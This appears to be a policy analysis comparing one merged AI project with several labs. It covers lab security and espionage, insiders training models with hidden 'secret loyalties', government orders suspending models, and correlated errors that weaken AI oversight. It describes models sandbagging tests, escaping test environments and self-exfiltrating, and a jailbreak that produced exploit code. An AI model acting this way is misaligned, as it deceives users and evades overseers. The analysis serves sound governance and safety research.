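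The messages included discussions of frontier models, according to Inc. Russia, so the intruders may have come close to learning valuable methods, though they were far from reaching the weights. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral, which sells security services to the US government, replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. There was no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

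Earlier that month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* identifies the suspect as a Saudi citizen. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The public does not know what the device recorded, if anything. A recording of executives could reveal plans and methods even if no one accessed the computers that hold a model.

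The clearest proven theft by an employee took place at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files, more than 500 documents according to Thiergart, to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files covered the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres, but did not include the weights of a frontier model. Google had a stronger reputation for security than most of its rivals, but Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took.

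None of these cases includes a proven theft of a leading closed model's weights. That is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a competent intelligence service would try to keep a theft secret. The cases do show that attackers can get into a lab through contractors, business software and trusted employees. Merging three labs would not remove any of these routes, because the merged lab would still need suppliers and staff, though it could afford to check them more carefully.

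AI models may also become insider threats. 24 Chasa reports that several leading labs disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat. Many defences against foreign spies would also help against such a model.

### Would a merger help?

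In their Forethought analysis of a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh a merger's stronger defences against the stronger and earlier attacks it might provoke. On RAND's scale, a lab that had faced routine operations might face top-priority ones after a merger, with a hundred times the budget. Moving from security level 3 (SL3) to SL4 would not be enough to offset that increase.

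Hadshar and Davidson also worry that a very large project might employ more people than the separate labs combined. Dean's forecast assumes that about 0.5 percent of the people with privileged access at the leading US lab secretly pass information to China, roughly the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. If each person is an independent risk, the chance that a lab has at least one spy rises from 39 percent when 100 people have access to 63 percent with 200 people and more than 99 percent with 1,000.

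Three labs that each gave access to 100 people would have a 78 percent chance of at least one spy among them. A merged project with 300 such people would have the same chance, and its spy might be able to reach everything. To be harder to steal from, the merged project would have to give fewer people access or vet them better. It might manage both, since the three labs employ people to do the same jobs. But cutting access would also make each separate lab safer.

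One objection to the argument about earlier attacks is that a merged project might attract more spies on a given date because pooling computing had given it a better model by then. Any lab would attract them later, once its model was as good. On this view, the fair comparison is between one project and three labs at the same level of capability, whatever the date. Much of the supposed disadvantage of merging then disappears, while the better funding and government protection remain.

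The objection is sound, but it removes only part of the problem. Announcing a national project could alarm China and prompt an attack before the project had trained anything. Foreign spies could also concentrate on a single target. Some defences take a fixed number of years to build, however capable the model is. If pooling computing power produced a dangerous model a year sooner, the project would have a year less to construct secure buildings and wait for better chips.

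In Dean's scenario, China reaches SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because it gathers its AI work in one development zone while American data centres remain scattered. The scenario also assumes that China moves early and imposes strict surveillance on its researchers. This forecast rests on several guesses, so it adds only modest support for the idea that one project is easier to defend.

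Forethought expects the US government to be able and willing to secure several labs, which would remove much of the security case for merging them. Its authors admit they are not security experts and say this is one of the main ways they could be wrong. If the government had only enough skilled people to protect one project properly, the case for merging would be much stronger.

They call it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, and their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than the number of projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, likewise found severe security weaknesses that the country would have to fix whether or not it launched a national project.

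### What one theft would cost

The damage from a theft depends on what the thief could already do. Leading American labs are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur. Suppose a Chinese lab is nine months behind the best American lab and the third-best American lab is two months behind the best. Stealing from the leader would save the Chinese lab nine months, and stealing from the third-best would still save seven. The presence of two similar labs hardly reduces what the thief gains.

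A merger might increase the loss from a theft by putting all the American computing into one model. If that raised the lead to 12 months, a theft would erase 12 months instead of seven to nine, or about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. If each lab and the merged project have a 10 percent annual chance of a leak, as assumed earlier, a theft from the merged project would have to do 2.7 times as much damage to cancel out the lower overall chance of a leak. The merger would therefore still reduce the expected loss, measured in months.

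Months are a poor measure of some harms. A criminal group may care only whether a model can help it with a particular attack. If all three labs have models that can, stealing any one of them is enough. A thief could also pass the model on without its safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The other two labs could then only help defenders respond.

Having several labs is a clearer advantage when the thief wants methods. Each lab has some techniques that the others lack, so stealing from one gives the thief only part of what the industry knows. A merged project would bring those techniques together. It could keep them in separate teams to limit what a thief could take, but then it would give up some of the benefit of merging and suffer the productivity losses that worry Thiergart.

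Intruders may also want to destroy or damage a model. Thiergart argues that this danger would remain even if China caught up, because each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other. If AI research were speeding up rapidly, a lab that lost weeks or months to an attack might never catch up. Having two undamaged labs would then help far more than it does after a theft, because they could carry on working.

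### The exploit that escaped from the NSA

EternalBlue is the best-known case of a guarded digital weapon leaking. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computers, built it to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software and kept the flaw secret for years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

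On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. Within days it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which had obtained a tool that one of the world's most capable agencies had developed.

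The comparison with a single guarded AI lab fits in two respects. The NSA had better security than any AI company has now, with vetted staff and separate networks, and it still lost control of the tool. Most of the victims had no part in creating or guarding it. A national AI project with SL5 protection could also lose control of its model, including to countries that could never have built it themselves.

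However, EternalBlue was much easier to move and use than a frontier model. It was a small program that ran on ordinary computers, more like a stolen training method than a stolen set of weights. A limit on outgoing data that would hold back terabytes of weights would have done little to stop it. Running a stolen large model also takes dozens of specialised chips, so a small criminal group would have more trouble using the weights than using EternalBlue, though a state or a large company would not.

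EternalBlue also depended on a single flaw, so Microsoft's fix protected any computer that had it. No single update can protect against a stolen model that can look for new flaws. But EternalBlue worked only while the flaw was unrepaired, so the NSA's secrecy kept everyone else exposed, whereas an AI lab can keep its model closed and still use it to find and report flaws.

The case also gives little reason to prefer several guarded labs to one. If three agencies had each held a copy of EternalBlue, the Shadow Brokers would have had three places to steal it from. Telling Microsoft about the flaw sooner would have given hospitals more time to install the fix.

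## What happens when an insider or a government takes control of a lab?

Someone who controls a lab can change how its model behaves for every customer, keep the best version for themselves or switch it off, whereas a thief who copies the model leaves the lab's own version unchanged. Having several labs makes it harder for a few insiders to do this to everyone at once, but it gives much less protection against a government with power over all the labs.

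### How a few insiders could capture a model

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could seize a country with AI that outperforms the best human experts. They think the most likely culprits are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them refuse or alert others. That check would disappear if AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one person.

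A lab could train a model to be this obedient quite openly. In one of their scenarios, a lab trains a model to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers decide this would slow the work down. The finished model carries out any legal instruction, however unethical, which could include giving the next model a secret loyalty.

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for its users. For example, the model might give that person's opponents bad advice. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal model would look for ways to help that person or group in situations nobody had planned for.

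An executive might start by demanding a version of the lab's best model with no restrictions or monitoring, claiming it would make them more productive. They could then have that model alter its successor's training to make it secretly loyal to them, without any human engineer needing to know. The successor would help build the next model and pass the loyalty on. Eventually an army or a government department might install systems descended from it. These could look like separate products and still share the same hidden loyalty, because they all came from one model or the same team of AI researchers.

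When Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025, building secret loyalties into a model was not practical. Researchers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to find, and the training took so much work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The report's authors expect both obstacles to shrink as models improve and labs automate their research. Even then, secret loyalties would threaten a state only if its army or government relied heavily on AI. An insider with sole access to a very capable model might not need to wait for that reliance, since they could use the model to hack military systems or design weapons.

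### Who would notice

A lab with no peers could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its model, because nobody outside the lab would have the expertise and comparable models needed for a proper audit. The model could also deliberately do badly in tests so that officials underestimated it. A rival with a similar model would know roughly how well it should perform, and might become suspicious.

Rival labs also gain from exposing one another's malpractice, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in their analysis of a single Western AI project. Customers can leave a lab whose models seem to favour its owners, so every lab has a reason to prove that its own models don't.

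These checks work only while the labs are close in ability. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as previously took three years. In that case, a lab four months ahead would have roughly the lead that ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. It might be able to break into its rivals' systems and corrupt their models too. Eight labs that are near the frontier today could therefore provide little oversight when it is most needed.

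More labs also mean more insiders who might try to make a model secretly loyal to them. Suppose each lab has a 10 percent chance over some period of ending up with such a model, and a lab with no rivals is never caught. With three labs, the chance that at least one has a secretly loyal model is 27 percent. If rivals expose half of these models, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 14 percent, still higher than the 10 percent for a single lab. Rivals have to catch about two thirds of them for three labs to do as well as one. If they catch nine tenths, the chance falls to 3 percent.

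That calculation assumes that one corrupted lab in three is as bad as a corrupted monopoly. For most customers it would be much less serious, since they could move to another lab. It might still be as serious for an army, because control of a third of a country's military robots could be enough for a coup. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters stopped other forces from intervening. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

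The extra labs may also be worse run. Private executives have wide freedom in how they run their companies, and a larger group of labs is more likely to include one whose founder answers to nobody. A public project could at least have legal safeguards that no private lab has adopted.

### Checks inside a lab

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes possible safeguards for a single project under the US government, but does not recommend creating one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model or refuse an AI system wider permissions. An internal audit team would examine how the project handled risk, and a separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause.

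Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve their complaint. A surrogate would speak for them so that they stayed anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse would also strengthen legal protection for whistleblowers. Urgent warnings could go through a system modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

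Davidson and colleagues focus on the steps an insider would have to take. They want labs to train models to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. They want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and they want security measures that also bind senior executives. They also want labs to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

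Many of these checks depend on people who can see what is going on. A dissent channel is little use once AI systems have replaced the engineers who would have used it. A powerful leader could also abolish or ignore a board. Hadshar and Davidson consider internal checks less robust than competition because a project can reverse its own policies, whereas rivals keep competing because their survival depends on it. They had not seen a plan for a single project that seemed nearly strong enough. However, governments could require the same internal checks of several labs, which would also address much of the concern about badly run labs.

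A single project would also be closer to the government. Forethought argues that officials have limited time, and there is only one president, so one project would get far more of their attention than each of several would. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and each would become less able to refuse the other.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use any AI model it bought for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on government work. Anthropic went to court, while OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified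 systems. Because there were several labs, one could refuse the government's terms, but the government could also punish that lab and buy from another.

### The order of 12 June

Four months after that dispute began, the government used a much stronger power against the same company. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

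At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a short greeting every minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

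Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message directed users to Claude Opus 4.8. Switching was harder for companies that had built Fable into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that some of these products adopted the newest model automatically, so a company might not know that it depended on Fable. A company might also have to repeat its tests on the substitute model and check its promises to customers before switching.

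Commerce cited national security but gave no details in the letter. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

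Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account, calling the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But Anthropic named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim, and the government published no comparable evidence for its own.

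Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It worked in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

The government kept some of the influence it had gained. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

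### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted under the rules governing sales of sensitive technology abroad, which allow it to send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but they usually concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

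The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Nobody had settled whether this applies to someone who types a question into a chatbot. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the government controls | Who is affected | How well existing law fits |
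|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Users who ask for them | Arguably, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Poorly, because the rules have not traditionally covered software used over the internet |

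The order had the widest of these effects. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government had at least a plausible legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which analysed the published text, was more doubtful. A user of Fable never receives its weights or source code, and Commerce stated in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from every country.

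The government's best reply is that if a foreign lab can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, then access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard analysis compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but under the rules, showing that version to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export.

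Congress may settle whether export controls cover the remote use of American technology. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to it, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly did so. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Customers lost the model within hours, so even a successful lawsuit would have come too late for them.

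### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under it, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government would help pick those partners, though the executive order gave no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The executive order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence.

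On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but officials had asked for this instead. The company complied, but it objected to such a process becoming permanent, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

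Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing system, because officials had set no thresholds in advance and acted only after people were using the model.

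The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both need government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most advanced models early, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing them with other governments.

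"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, whatever the executive order states. Secrecy makes such licensing easier to abuse. Conner gives the example of an administration that approves its own party as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party. An administration could also hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. In a bad enough case, political leaders could gain the exclusive access to powerful AI that worries Davidson and colleagues, without inserting a secret loyalty into any model.

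### One switch, two uses

The order also showed that a government can quickly withdraw a dangerous closed model. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, the order would have protected the public by removing, in less than five hours, a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic then repaired the safeguards and restored the service in under three weeks. Officials could use the same power if auditors discovered a secret loyalty in a widely used closed model, but they could not withdraw a model whose weights had been published.

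Few people in this debate want to abolish the government's power to block AI models. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe ones, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both want Congress to set the rules for using this power. Anthropic calls for a fair and transparent process based on technical facts, while Conner would add public disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president.

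Better rules would make misuse less likely but would not remove the dependence. The June order also hurt people it should have protected. Organisations that used Mythos to defend their software lost it for two weeks or more, and Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A narrower order aimed at the dangerous requests might have avoided much of this harm.

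### Are three American labs independent of Washington?

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic alone, so customers could still turn to OpenAI or Google. By 26 June, two of the three leading labs were restricting their newest models at the government's request. Having several labs in one country therefore protects customers when the government is in a dispute with one lab, but not when a policy applies to all the labs.

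Suppose each of three labs has a 10 percent chance in a given year that the government blocks its newest model. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it blocks all three is 0.1 percent. If half of each lab's risk comes from policies that cover every lab, the beta-factor model puts the chance at about 5 percent. Having three labs instead of one would then halve the risk of losing every new model, instead of cutting it to a hundredth. The 50 percent share is a guess, but the events of June make a very low share hard to defend.

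Unlike most shared causes of failure, a government can target a lab that resists and leave the others alone, as the Pentagon did, which gives the others a reason to cooperate. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even so, several private labs can resist more easily than one government-run project could, because each can go to court or refuse a contract.

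### Labs elsewhere and open weights

A lab in another country gives customers a supplier that the US government cannot switch off. After the June order, some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. For now, most alternatives near the frontier are Chinese. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). But he also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate.

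Chinese labs also answer to their government. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The American order stopped foreigners from using a model that remained on American servers. China's draft would not restrict this kind of use, whether through a website, an app or a programming interface, but it would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas.

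China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Other open-source exports would need a licence, though under a simplified procedure. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

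Users abroad could therefore keep Kimi K3.1 Pro and every other model already published, whatever Beijing decides. They could not count on getting future models, because officials could delay or refuse even a simplified licence. Without new releases, the back-up would lose value gradually instead of disappearing overnight as Fable did.

Open weights free a user from the developer's government only if the user can also run them. A company that rents chips from an American cloud provider still depends on a firm that Washington can give orders to. A hospital group or a government with its own data centre could keep working despite an order from either capital, though with a somewhat older model.

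Publishing a model's weights does not prove that its developer was honest. An insider, or an official with power over the lab, could give an open model a secret loyalty before its release. Outsiders could search the weights for it, but if they found it, each organisation running the model would have to learn of the problem and replace its own copy.

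## Would many developers fail independently?

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and many developers rely on the same chips, cloud companies and training methods. A second developer is still very useful when the first goes offline, but less useful for catching the first model's errors. Security researchers argued over the same problem two decades ago because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

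### The case against Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Windows endangered society because almost everyone used it. They cited one estimate that Windows had 94 percent of the US consumer market and another that its share was above 97 percent. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next), had already spread very fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

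A company with ten identical servers can cope when one server's disk breaks, but a worm that can infect one server can infect all ten. Geer and colleagues therefore distinguished redundancy, having more of the same, from diversity, having different kinds. Redundancy protects against random faults, but only diversity limits an attack that can reach every copy.

They treated unique and essential systems, such as the computers that control flights at an airport, as a separate problem. A country can identify these and concentrate its defences around them. By that reasoning, a lab should guard its unreleased weights heavily, and society should also avoid having thousands of organisations depend on one released model.

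In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Geer, Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. An airline standardises its fleet because a uniform one is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design fault grounds one of them. The analyst Michael Gartenberg added that a company with several operating systems has to secure all of them. According to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, he also noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 security advisories from a leading response centre involved Linux or other open-source software. Geer agreed that a Linux monoculture would be just as bad.

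Much of this disagreement comes from whether one considers a single company or a whole society. A company that runs three systems gives an intruder three sets of flaws to try. But if a third of all companies use each system, a worm that works on only one system can't infect the other two thirds. Each company saves money by choosing the popular system, while most of the risk this creates falls on others.

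The computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider sorted attacks by type in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Diversity helps against attacks that exploit software flaws. It does little against an intruder who abuses the trust between machines, and it can make configuration mistakes more likely because administrators have more kinds of system to set up. Birman and Schneider favoured keeping a common system while automatically varying the internal details of each copy, so that one attack would not work unchanged on all of them.

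### A bad update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update specified what suspicious behaviour CrowdStrike's software should look for. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

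Those machines made up less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. A supplier can therefore cause widespread disruption without a near-monopoly if enough airlines, hospitals and banks use it. Diversity did limit the damage, because Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers with other security software kept working.

The CrowdStrike fault was accidental, and it spread through the channel the company normally used to protect all its customers quickly against new threats. A closed AI lab repairs its models through a similar channel, which could deliver a faulty version just as widely. CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release such updates in stages, which limits the harm from a faulty update but also delays protection against new threats.

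### One model beneath many applications

Shelby points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) that a fault in a widely used AI model can simultaneously affect every firm that relies on it. The fault may also be harder to notice than a crash. In Shelby's example, a bank's model for approving credit makes gradually worse decisions as the bank takes on a new type of customer, but still answers every application on time. A spare model would not help the bank until someone noticed the problem.

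A shared model also attracts attackers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model of financial firms that all depend on one provider. In this model, the provider becomes a more valuable target as more firms use it, and above a certain number of firms, a rational attacker concentrates on it. The paper's figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. Spreading the firms over several providers would make each provider less rewarding to attack.

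How much an organisation gains from other providers depends on whether it can switch to them. Shelby calls a use of AI substitutable if another model could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue for a while in a slower or simpler form, and irreducible if the service stops when the model does.

A bank's customer-service chatbot is degradable as long as the bank keeps a call centre with enough staff to take over. If it cuts the call centre because the chatbot works well, it no longer has a working fallback. A model that checks payments for suspicious activity is irreducible if the bank has scrapped the older rule-based program it replaced. Shelby recommends keeping such rules up to date, rehearsing the switch to them, and putting a layer of software between the bank's applications and the model so that the bank can change providers. Banks should also assess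 all their uses of each provider together, because ten minor tools that stop at once may amount to a major failure.

A hospital could apply the same test. If a model drafts clinical notes, doctors can write their own for a few days, though they will see fewer patients. If a model picks out the most urgent scans, the hospital needs either enough radiologists to manage without it or a second model that staff have already tested on the hospital's own scans and connected to its records. A sudden failure, or a government order like the one in June, would leave no time to test and connect a replacement.

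The other providers also need spare capacity to take on a failed provider's customers. If three labs each serve a third of the market and one shuts down, the other two must each supply 50 percent more computing. Labs that already use nearly all their chips could not do this quickly, so hospitals and banks would need to reserve capacity in advance or agree on who gets priority.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

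Any working spare model can keep a service running, but to catch mistakes, the spare must be right when the first model is wrong. Engineers once hoped to get this kind of backup from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method works well if the teams' programs fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification without talking to one another. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it was run on a million random ones. Versions failed together more often than they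 would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

The students had not copied from one another. The same researchers later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in difficult geometry. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program, and supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

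*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Each of 23 models from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the trial cases. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The specification called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

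Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting did not remove the shared error, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests. The share of flawless results rose only from 56 percent for single programs to 68 percent for groups.

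*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. About two thirds of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the success rate from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given.

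### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Tests of knowledge and judgement show the same overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33 percent. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

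Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. Even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design, two accurate models were more likely to share mistakes than two inaccurate ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two good models often agree because both are usually right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues therefore use (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. The result is 0 for independent models and higher for models whose mistakes overlap. Across 130 models, this measure rose with ability, even though the researchers compared each model only with those from other developers.

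More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to pick the better of two answers. The models were right 92 percent of the time on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

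Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation between judges, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The second and third judges therefore add much less new evidence than two independent judges would, even though all three have different brands.

If each of three labs had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three would fail that year would be 0.1 percent if their failures were independent. If their failures were as strongly correlated as these errors, the beta-factor model would put that chance at about 5.6 percent. But a correlation between wrong answers does not show that thefts or outages would coincide. This correlation matters most when people use one model to check another, or switch to another model because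 the first cannot handle a problem.

Taking a majority vote among models can even give worse answers than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority answer was often still wrong because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

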